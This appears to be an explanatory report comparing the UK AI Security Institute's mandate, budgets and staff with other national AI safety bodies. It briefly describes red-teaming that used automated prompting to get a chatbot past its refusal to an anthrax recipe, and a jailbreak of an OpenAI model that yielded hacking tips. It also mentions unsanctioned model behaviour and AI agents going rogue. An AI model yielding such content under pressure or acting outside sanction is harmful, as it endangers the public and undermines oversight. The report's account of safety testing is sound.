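# National AI safety institutes: the mandate, budget and staff of the UK AI Security Institute compared with newer bodies

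## What is a national AI safety institute, and what is it meant to do?

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI models and reports on their risks. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United Kingdom opened the first such institute in November 2023, and more than a dozen governments have since set up or announced similar bodies. Their names vary and keep changing. The British body (the UK institute) began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American body (the US centre) began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since 2026.

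### Why governments wanted testers of their own

In early 2023 the companies that built the leading AI models knew far more about them than any government did. Britain had chosen to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, an approach that looked less adequate after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The government also had almost nobody who could examine a model and check its developer's claims. Ian Hogarth, chair of the government's new AI taskforce, recalled in a progress report from the AI Security Institute (2024) that the science and technology department had just one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023.

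In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) warned, for example, that a model approaching human ability at writing software could add to cyber threats, and that one that gets better at modelling biology could add to biological threats. The Taskforce argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for such abilities because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework".

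In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because pay in the field had risen sharply and AI companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. By May 2024, Hogarth reported a team of more than 30 technical researchers. Existing regulators would presumably have faced the same recruiting problem, which is one reason to build a specialist body that can hire differently.

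### From a taskforce to an international network

The government announced the taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. On 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ministers made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its job was to test frontier models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Some of the taskforce's work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities, stayed in the department as policy functions, according to PublicTechnology's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*. That left the institute with a narrow remit, which the founding policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described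 as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI.

The United States announced an institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration that set up a network of such bodies. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the signatories as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The AI Security Institute instead dates the network's founding to November 2024, probably because the network's members first met that month, in San Francisco.

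The international network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the title in December 2025, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reported, and the UK became coordinator. The AI Security Institute's page *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The list omits Germany and Italy, which signed in Seoul, and includes Kenya, which did not. Membership is a poor guide to which governments have an institute, since India has one but is not a member.

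### Five functions

Araujo and colleagues list three core functions (research, standards and cooperation), and evaluations are part of all three. Treating evaluation as its own function and splitting cooperation into advice to the home government and work with foreign partners makes five.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Red-teaming is an evaluation in which testers try to make the model or its safeguards fail so that someone can fix the faults. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes four experts at the UK institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and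 a recipe. The team shares such findings with the developer, which tries to repair the safeguard and reports back. A test like this shows that a safeguard can fail under sustained attack, but measuring how much the answer would have helped a real attacker takes a different experiment. Critics cited by Araujo and colleagues also argue that developers can game benchmarks and red-teaming, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects where people use it.

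The AI Security Institute also researches questions that no single test can settle, such as how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lag behind the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. On cyber tasks, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. The gap is roughly how much warning a government has between a hacking ability appearing in a closed model, which its maker can restrict, and the same ability appearing in an open one, which nobody can recall.

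Safety institutes also use their findings to write standards and guidance for others. In July 2024 the US centre published a voluntary draft guide for developers on managing the misuse of powerful models. It listed the kinds of attacker to plan for, ways to define a threshold of unacceptable risk, and measures against theft of the model. Araujo and colleagues distinguish between developing a standard and setting one that others must follow or do follow in practice. They found that most institutes develop standards in some form, but that only a few had plans to set them in 2024.

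AI safety institutes also advise government. On 29 November 2026, for example, the UK institute's two directors briefed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The next day he told a parliamentary committee that the institute believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It is hard to tell from outside how much the letter influenced that decision.

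International coordination has so far produced mostly documents about method, although members have also tested models jointly. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators. It covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks and draw out a model's full ability, and which settings to hold constant so that evaluations are comparable. Without such agreement, two institutes can test the same model and get different results because their methods differ. Some governments also make arrangements in pairs. The memorandum described in ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* provides for joint research and staff exchanges. Funding is a weak point. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the US think tank IAPS, proposed joint funding to help set up a secretariat and support working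 groups whose members lack resources.

### How an institute differs from a regulator, a funder and a university centre

The UK institute depends on voluntary access to models, which a developer grants by agreement and can withdraw. Unlike a regulator, which can order a company to do something and penalise it for refusing, the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It also does not license releases. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, reported early on that the institute offered its results as early warnings, not as a stamp of "safe" or "unsafe", and that developers still decided whether to release a model.

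Araujo and colleagues mostly defend this arrangement. They argue that an institute without regulatory duties can stay small and quick, attract experts and avoid political fights. Companies still have a reason to cooperate, because governments might impose stronger measures if they refuse, but that incentive weakens where companies think no law is coming. Araujo and colleagues also acknowledge that a body which relies on developers' goodwill may grow too close to them, and that voluntary testing may reduce support for effective regulation. They accept that putting technical expertise and regulatory power in one agency could make the rules sounder.

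A research funder pays scientists elsewhere and needs few of its own, whereas an AI safety institute that cannot run tests itself has lost most of its purpose. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the UK institute's technical staff its most critical asset and advise it against becoming a funder. The distinction is not strict in practice, since the institute launched its own grant programme in 2024.

University centres also employ people who can test models, but they usually choose their own questions and publish what they find, while a government institute works on what ministers and security agencies need to know and may keep its findings confidential. techUK reported that the UK institute would publish only selected results and keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the work. Araujo and colleagues suggest that being part of the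 state has probably helped institutes to negotiate access to models and to see sensitive information from other agencies.

### The first wave, as it looked in October 2024

When Araujo and colleagues wrote, seven jurisdictions had something like an institute. They grouped the British, American and Japanese bodies as a "first wave". All three were technical organisations inside government with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI. None was responsible for AI policy in general, and none could regulate. The British process that led to the Bletchley summit had strongly influenced all three.

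The work differed considerably even within this group. Only the UK institute had published substantial evaluations. The US centre had the most detailed plans, and the Japanese institute had said it would draw on its partners' tests rather than do its own research and development. The remaining four fitted less well. The EU AI Office had a safety unit but was also a regulator under the EU's AI Act. Singapore had repurposed an existing centre, Canada had announced an institute but given few details, and France gave innovation more weight than safety.

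| Jurisdiction | Body in October 2024 | Place in the typology | Funding that Araujo and colleagues listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Safety Institute | First wave | £100 million until 2030 |
| US | AI Safety Institute | First wave | $10 million for 2024/2025 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | First wave | Unclear |
| EU | AI Office | Same period, but distinct | €46.5 million for set-up |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Possibly similar to the first wave | $37 million for set-up in 2022; later funding unclear |
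| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Possibly similar to the first wave | C$50 million, no period given |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Possibly a new trend | Unclear |

The typology is now out of date, as several of these bodies have new names and some have new duties. The paper also warned that returns will diminish if each new institute runs the same general tests on the same models, a concern that has become more pressing as the number of institutes has grown. It suggested that countries specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, could work on the governance of compute (the processing power needed to train and run models) because of their place in the chip supply chain.

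### How to read the budgets and headcounts

The last column of that table lists multi-year funding, single-year funding and start-up costs together, so readers cannot use it to rank the seven bodies.

Headline budgets and staff counts can mislead, as an invented example shows. Northland announces $50 million for its new institute over five years, or $10 million a year. Of that, $4 million goes to universities as grants, which may buy good research but do not pay for government testers. The institute has the other $6 million a year for its own staff, compute and running costs. Southland's institute has $12 million a year for these, twice as much, even though Northland's announced figure is about four times as large. Southland's institute also reports 25 technical staff, meaning people who design, build or run evaluations and research. Northland's has 15, because the rest of its 40 employees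 work on policy and operations.

Real budget figures can also mislead when they cover different periods. The New York Times report compared £360 million of government money for the UK institute, about $480 million, with the roughly $10 million that the US centre would receive this year, which suggests a ratio of 48 to 1. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) compared single years and put the American allocation at about one-eighth of the British. On that basis, the UK institute gets some $80 million a year, and the £360 million would cover about six years.

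Headcounts are also hard to compare. The UK institute's "over 30 technical researchers" in May 2024 and the "roughly 100 employees" in the New York Times report of 2026 are counts of different groups, so they don't show how fast the technical staff grew. A headcount may also include posts that a government has approved but not yet filled.

Some support doesn't appear in an institute's budget. At its launch, the UK institute received priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of supercomputers that it shares with other researchers. That access has value, but adding the £300 million to the institute's budget would be wrong. To interpret any funding figure, a reader needs to know its date, the years it covers and what it pays for. For compute, it also helps to know whether the institute buys its own or uses someone else's.

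## How much money and how many people does the UK institute have?

The UK institute had a planned budget of £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for 2026/27. In October 2026 the Treasury announced a further £120 million but did not say what period it covers. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, strategy and operations teams. The size of those other teams is unclear because published figures for the whole workforce range from "roughly 100" to "hundreds".

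### The regular budget

The £100 million that the government gave the taskforce in 2023 is a poor guide to the institute's present budget. Some of the taskforce's work stayed in the department, so part of the money may never have reached the institute. Even the full amount, spread over the seven years to 2030, would be only about £14 million a year, less than a quarter of what the institute now receives.

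The next large sum came from the Spending Review of June 2025, which set all departments' budgets for several years. The institute was then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, DSIT received £2 billion to carry out the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, including £240 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets up to 2028/29 but capital budgets up to 2029/30, so on its own the £240 million could have meant £80 million a year for three years or £60 million a year for four.

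In its year-by-year research budgets, published in October 2025, DSIT planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). These figures show that the £240 million covers the four later years and excludes the £66 million. The fourth year is probably included because government accounts treat research as investment rather than day-to-day spending. The UK government's press release on the same budgets, *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, listed the £240 million as a single sum, and newspapers have repeated it in that form.

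Under this plan the institute's budget falls by 9% in 2026/27 and then stays flat. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £57 million in 2026/27 prices. DSIT explained in a footnote that the money was to "maintain current operations". The same plan raises the budget of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. The institute's allocation is the smallest in DSIT's table, at about 0.4% of the £55.4 billion total. So in late 2025 the government was describing the institute as a world leader but did not plan for it to grow.

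DSIT called these planned figures a guide and warned that they would not necessarily match the final accounts, because it could move money between years and take it away from programmes that underspent. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as the business magazine Raconteur reported. The institute's budget presumably moved with it.

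Many accounts still use the older annual figure of £66 million. In September 2026 Mint, an Indian newspaper, wrote that the institute got £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The £66 million was for the previous financial year, and the £240 million is the total for the following four years, or £60 million a year. The institute's website also gives "£66m in funding per financial year", on a page that still names Adam Beaumont as interim director, a post he left in August 2026. The Associated Press comparison implied about $80 million a year, which fits the newer figure better because it equals £60 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used in May.

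### The extra £120 million

On 24 October 2026, a year after it published the flat budget and four days before the next annual Budget, the government announced more money for AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The announcement followed security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Two days before it, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The timing suggests that these events helped the institute's case, though officials had presumably started work on the Budget before the shutdowns.

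HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the £120 million as an "additional" investment for testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. It gives no time period for this sum, although it lists an extra £23 million for the AI Economics Institute over the next three years and £10 million a year for work on AI and jobs. Two later summaries of the Budget, techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) and an article in Professional Security (2026), repeat the £120 million figure and also give no time period.

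The annual budget depends heavily on the period the new £120 million covers. The table below adds this money to the 2025 plan, assuming it starts in April 2027 and the government spreads it evenly.

| Financial year | 2025 plan (£ million) | With £120 million in one year | With £120 million over two years | With £120 million over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
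| 2027/28 | 60 | 180 | 120 | 100 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 100 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 240 | 360 | 360 | 360 |

Three years seems most likely because it matches both the end of the existing plan and the period for the AI Economics Institute. The institute would then have about £100 million a year from April 2027, two-thirds more than the 2025 plan allowed. This is a guess, and some of the money could arrive before April 2027 or after March 2030.

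The same Budget paid for several other bodies with similar purposes, and their money doesn't belong in the institute's total. techUK counted £415 million for AI security, of which the institute's £120 million is 29%. The rest consists of:

- £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab
- £70 million for a centre at the National Cyber Security Centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure
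- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend against attacks

Professional Security also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate cases of AI agents going rogue. This unit is perhaps the easiest to confuse with the institute, because the institute also studies whether people can keep control of AI systems.

### What the £360 million figure probably means

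The £360 million figure comes from a May 2026 New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express, that gave no breakdown. Although it equals £240 million plus £120 million, it can't have been calculated that way, because the Treasury announced the £120 million five months later.

Other combinations of the published sums come close to £360 million but don't match it. The taskforce's £100 million and the £240 million make £340 million, the £66 million for 2025/26 and the £240 million make £306 million, and all three make £406 million. The £360 million would fit if the institute and the taskforce before it had spent about £54 million up to March 2025, which is plausible for a body that was still hiring. It would then cover roughly seven years, from 2023 to 2030. The New York Times may equally have had a figure from officials that was calculated differently.

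A figure of £360 million in a source from before October 2026 probably includes money that the institute had already spent. Since then, the figure could also mean the institute's funding for the four years from April 2026, if all of the £120 million falls in the years to 2029/30.

### What the money pays for

DSIT's plan has a single line for the institute and doesn't divide the money between pay, compute, contractors and grants, though rough limits on some of these amounts are possible.

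Pay is probably a smaller share of the budget than one might expect of a research body. According to The Indian Express, employees other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. If 100 technical employees all earned that maximum, their salaries would come to £14.5 million. If pensions, national insurance and other employment costs added half as much again, the total would be about £22 million, or a third of the £66 million budget. The true figure for 100 people is presumably lower, since few will earn the maximum, although every ten additional employees could add up to £2.2 million. The remaining two-thirds has to cover senior leaders, the policy and operations teams, compute, contractors, grants and offices, including one in San Francisco that the AI Security Institute announced in May 2024 as a way to hire more talent and work closely with the US centre.

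The AI Security Institute says its grants total more than £15 million but doesn't say over how many years. Grants of £15 million would take 23% of a £66 million budget if paid out in a single year, or less than 8% a year if spread evenly over three. The institute also says it can "mobilize" this money, which could include contributions from partners, so some of the £15 million may not come from its own budget.

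The grants go to outside researchers through several programmes. The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and the systemic safety grants cover AI's effects on society and its institutions. The Challenge Fund supports work on threats such as the misuse of AI and the failure of critical systems. It has £5 million and awards up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It isn't clear whether the £15 million includes this £5 million.

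Much of the AI Security Institute's compute comes from other budgets. The institute now has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute, in the AI Research Resource and in a separate programme to build a larger machine. Civil Service World reported that the 2025 Spending Review funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource separately from the institute's £240 million. Isambard-AI, one of the machines in the AI Research Resource, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025.

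The £1.5 billion is about 23 times the institute's annual budget but, like the £300 million at its launch, it is the cost of shared machines. The value of the institute's share depends on how many hours of processing it uses and what a commercial supplier would charge for them. A new institute in a country without public supercomputers would have to buy the same processing power from its own budget, so it would get less research for the same money.

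Supercomputers also can't meet all of the institute's needs, because it can run open-weight models on them but not closed ones. A red team that sends thousands of automated prompts to a closed model uses a lot of the developer's processing power, which someone has to pay for. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will support the AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in model credits. Those credits are for the lab, not the institute, but they give an idea of how much access could cost. If developers also let the institute use their models free of charge, its budget understates the cost of its work, and it depends on the companies for processing power as well as for permission to test.

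Contractors also make the institute's size harder to measure, because an outside firm that builds a test for the institute adds to its spending and output but not to its headcount.

### How many people work there

The clearest figures are for researchers and technical staff. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher in June 2023. Later that year a minister told Parliament that the taskforce had 14, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. By May 2024 the AI Security Institute had more than 30. DSIT wrote in its 2025/26 annual report that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff. "Technical staff" can include engineers who build testing software, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the team seems to have roughly tripled in under two years.

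In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the UK government also claims that the institute has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body. This is probably true, given how small most other institutes are, but the claim comes from the team's funder.

The size of the whole organisation is much less certain. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026. But the AI Security Institute lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately from its "100+ technical staff", so the total must be higher than the technical count. The newspaper may have reported the technical figure as the total.

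A much larger number comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems and people. In September 2026 it hired Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategy principal at the institute. Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, wrote that during Goebelbecker's two years there the institute grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff". Literally, that means at least 200 people, with perhaps as many in policy and operations as in technical work. But the phrase is a loose one from an announcement about a new chief executive, and it may include contractors or people on loan from other organisations. The safest estimate is more than 100 technical staff and an unknown number of others.

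None of these figures is a full-time-equivalent total, which would count two half-time employees as one. The difference can matter when senior staff have other jobs. Jade Leung, for instance, was the institute's chief technology officer when she also became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* noted that the institute was then no longer her sole focus. A headcount would still have included her as one employee.

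### Budget per technical employee

The institute's £66 million budget comes to about £660,000 for each of its 100 technical staff, who build and run the tests. This is more than four times the £145,000 that an employee below the senior leadership can earn, because the budget also covers policy and support staff, grants to universities and processing power.

The figure is also a maximum, because "100+" could mean more than 100 technical staff. With 130, it would be about £508,000. Under the lower 2026/27 budget, it would be £600,000 with 100 technical staff and about £462,000 with 130.

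The budget per technical employee can rise even as the institute becomes less able to test models. If 20 of 100 technical employees left and the institute didn't replace them, the figure would rise from £660,000 to £825,000. The new money could also raise it. With £100 million a year, the institute would need about 150 technical staff to keep the figure at £660,000. If it can't find them, it will have to spend more on compute, contractors and grants, or leave some of the money unspent. The number of technical staff in 2027 and 2028 will be a better sign of growth than the budget.

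### Pay and recruitment

A salary of £145,000 (about $195,000) is high for government but low for a good AI researcher in the industry. Many of the institute's employees turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, according to The Indian Express. Some described the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests a few years of public service rather than a career, though their contracts may not set such a limit.

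The institute offers these people work they couldn't easily do elsewhere. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads its red team, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. His team recently broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. A researcher at one company would rarely get to attack all its competitors' models with their agreement and then help repair them.

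Recruits come from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes experts "drawn from around the world" with direct experience of the frontiers of AI. Among the senior staff, Leung led the governance team at OpenAI, and Beaumont was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence and cyber agency. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, sits on the advisory board.

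Staff hired from AI companies bring knowledge that the institute would struggle to get otherwise. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how developers train their leading models, but someone who has worked on such models can at least judge what is probably going on inside a company. The drawback is that the institute tests the products of its employees' former, and perhaps future, employers. A researcher who expects to return to a company in two years has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

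Financial interests are a more direct problem, and removing them can cost a lot of money. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. A stake worth $100,000 in early 2023 would then be worth up to $22.5 million, before accounting for any new shares issued since. Hogarth called the decision "expensive" but right. Few governments can expect many recruits to accept a loss like that. Staff who leave an AI company today may well own shares in it, so the problem isn't limited to investors.

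### Changes of leadership and the risk of losing staff

The institute has had three directors since it opened. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, left in August 2025 to become interim director general for AI at DSIT, where his responsibilities still included the institute, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. A year later the government chose him to lead a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This is a different body from the 2023 taskforce.

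Beaumont took over as interim director in September 2025. Transformer interpreted his appointment as a sign that the institute would focus on national security and work more closely with the intelligence agencies. He returned to GCHQ after about eleven months.

His successor, Henry de Zoete, advised Michael Gove, then education secretary, and was digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). He also founded a company that went through Y Combinator, an American programme for start-ups, and helped set up the institute in 2023. From March 2026 he was a part-time adviser to DSIT on AI and investment.

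Nate Burnikell, the institute's new chief strategy officer, was promoted from within. The UK government's *Nate Burnikell*, his official biography, shows that he was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and then held several senior posts at the institute. Most recently he was deputy director of its research unit, where he led the technical research and evaluation teams. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) is therefore misleading in presenting him, like de Zoete, as joining from outside. His promotion kept some continuity at a time when the director was new.

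The institute lost its chief technology officer soon afterwards, at the end of September 2026, when Leung gave up that post and her job as the prime minister's adviser for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the government promised to appoint a new adviser but named no new chief technology officer. That gap is probably more serious than a change of director, because the institute depends on its technical reputation to recruit.

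These changes came just after the reorganisation of July 2026, which Hogarth had criticised. Raconteur reported his warning that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. He knows the institute's staff well, but as its chair he also has an interest in protecting it from disruption. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that a new department costs at least £15 million at the outset and far more in lost productivity.

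In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko argued that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, in which AI companies could produce three generations of frontier models. He asked the government to ensure that the institute kept its momentum. Computer Weekly reported that Ruth Anderson, the minister who replied, pointed to the AI minister's new cabinet role. A cabinet seat may well help the institute get money and attention, and the £120 million followed three months later, but it does less for staff who aren't sure who their manager will be.

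The departures since July don't prove Hogarth right. Beaumont held an interim post and returned to his previous employer, Leung gave personal reasons and kept a role, and Goebelbecker left to run an organisation. All three were senior, whereas the warning applies mainly to ordinary staff. The best test would be to compare the share of technical staff who leave each year before and after July 2026. A researcher who can earn several times as much at an AI company needs little other reason to leave, and the institute needs to keep the 100 it has while it looks for more.

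## What is the UK institute responsible for, and can it make developers cooperate?

The UK institute is now responsible for the most serious security risks of advanced AI, but it can't make a developer hand over a model or stop a release. At a parliamentary hearing on 13 October 2026, Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, told MPs that the whole system was voluntary for the moment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

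### How ministers have changed the mandate

The institute opened in 2023 with a remit ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In the founding paper, the UK government described the institute's research as a first step that would inform its AI rules. Three years later, the research is well under way, but Parliament has passed no law on the safety of frontier models.

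Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, narrowed the institute's remit in February 2025. He announced its new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February and explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also gave it a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was dealing with through other programmes.

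On the same day, Kyle (2025) said in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better described what the team had "always focussed on". That is only partly true, given the broad remit of 2023. But the remit changed less than the new name suggests. Kyle warned that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so research on loss of control stayed within the remit.

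Kyle also instructed the institute to test models from any country, whether open or closed. The institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission after its release, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model in depth or to test any model before release.

When the institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services moved with it, according to Verdict, a business technology publication. Responsibility for AI regulation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. So the government's testers and the officials who would write a testing law now work in different departments, although Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has a post in both. On 30 November, the page on the institute's website with the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell to the prime minister still listed the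 institute under the abolished department.

On the same day, 10 Downing Street announced that the institute would also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami and make its expertise available to other countries. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that one of his aims is for independent experts to be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. For now, he is only offering companies the institute's help with such checks and asking them to be open. The standards are for discussion and won't be binding unless governments adopt them. The announcement gave no staff numbers for the new work, which will presumably occupy some of the people who test models.

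| Date | Change to the mandate | How the government made it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Testing for risks from bias and misinformation to loss of control | Policy paper |
| February 2025 | Focus on security and crime; bias and free speech dropped | Minister's letter and statement |
| July 2026 | Move from the science department to the Cabinet Office | Prime minister's reorganisation |
| November 2026 | International standards; help for other countries | Prime minister's announcement |

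### Why the institute has no powers of its own

None of these changes needed an act of Parliament, because no act created the institute. It is part of a government department, and ministers can redirect it as they would any other team of officials. They have less control over the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In a written answer, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, the minister Clark (2025) noted that the Turing was independent. Kyle had proposed that it shift towards defence and national security, but the Turing was managing that change itself.

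Being part of a department lets the institute respond quickly to new risks. It also makes its position less secure, since a future minister could narrow its remit again or close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

The institute has no legal powers, such as a right to demand documents or a test, because no statute gives it any. Infobae reported that Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged at the October hearing that it could not block even a model it considered dangerous. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers over developers.

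### How voluntary access works

The institute's access to models starts with an agreement between the government and a developer. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to the institute, according to Greg Clark, who then chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. But Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get models from some of them for testing before release. Clark's committee wanted the next government to name the companies that refused, which would have put pressure on them without a new law.

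Cooperation later improved. techUK (2025) attributed the institute's access to partnerships with the leading companies. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister called the institute one of the only labs in the world to have "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models. "Engaged with" is vague and doesn't mean that the institute tested every model.

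The developer then lets the institute use the model before its public release. The testers may get only the version that customers will use, or they may also get one without its safeguards, which is better for measuring what the model can do. Information about training would also help, but the institute's researchers don't get it for the leading models. In September 2026 the Commons business committee asked four developers about access to both models and training data, so MPs evidently think access to the model alone is not enough.

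No law sets a minimum time for the tests, and the developer chooses the release date. In the second week of September 2026, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "only last week", before its public release. Astra came out that month. If the spokesperson meant "last week" literally, at least some testing took place within days of the release, when OpenAI had little time to fix any serious problems. Testing may well have begun earlier.

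Developers do act on some of the institute's findings. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, stated that the institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. This is the best argument for the voluntary system, because the companies made these repairs without a legal order. But Narayan didn't say how many vulnerabilities there were, how serious they were, or whether the companies had left any others alone.

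The institute also shares its findings with government departments and, under the policy Kyle set out, its research with Britain's allies. It publishes selected results, including some that embarrass a developer, such as a report on unsanctioned behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos 5. It is less clear whether developers can see a report in advance or ask for changes. According to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, the institute's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, so they can't easily provide the missing information.

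If the institute finds something alarming, the company judges the evidence and decides what to do. MPs asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they would respond to a warning from the institute or the intelligence agencies. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI promised to check it at once and said the company could halt a model's training or deployment. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported that both men also said a developer can't always switch off a model that runs on another firm's computers.

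Voluntary access also gives the institute little information about what goes wrong after release. When Narayan answered a question in March 2026 about how the institute receives systematic information on AI incidents in critical national infrastructure, he described its close collaboration with developers but didn't name any reporting system. A power station or hospital could therefore have a serious AI incident without the institute hearing about it.

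### Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

On 16 June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But on 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it.

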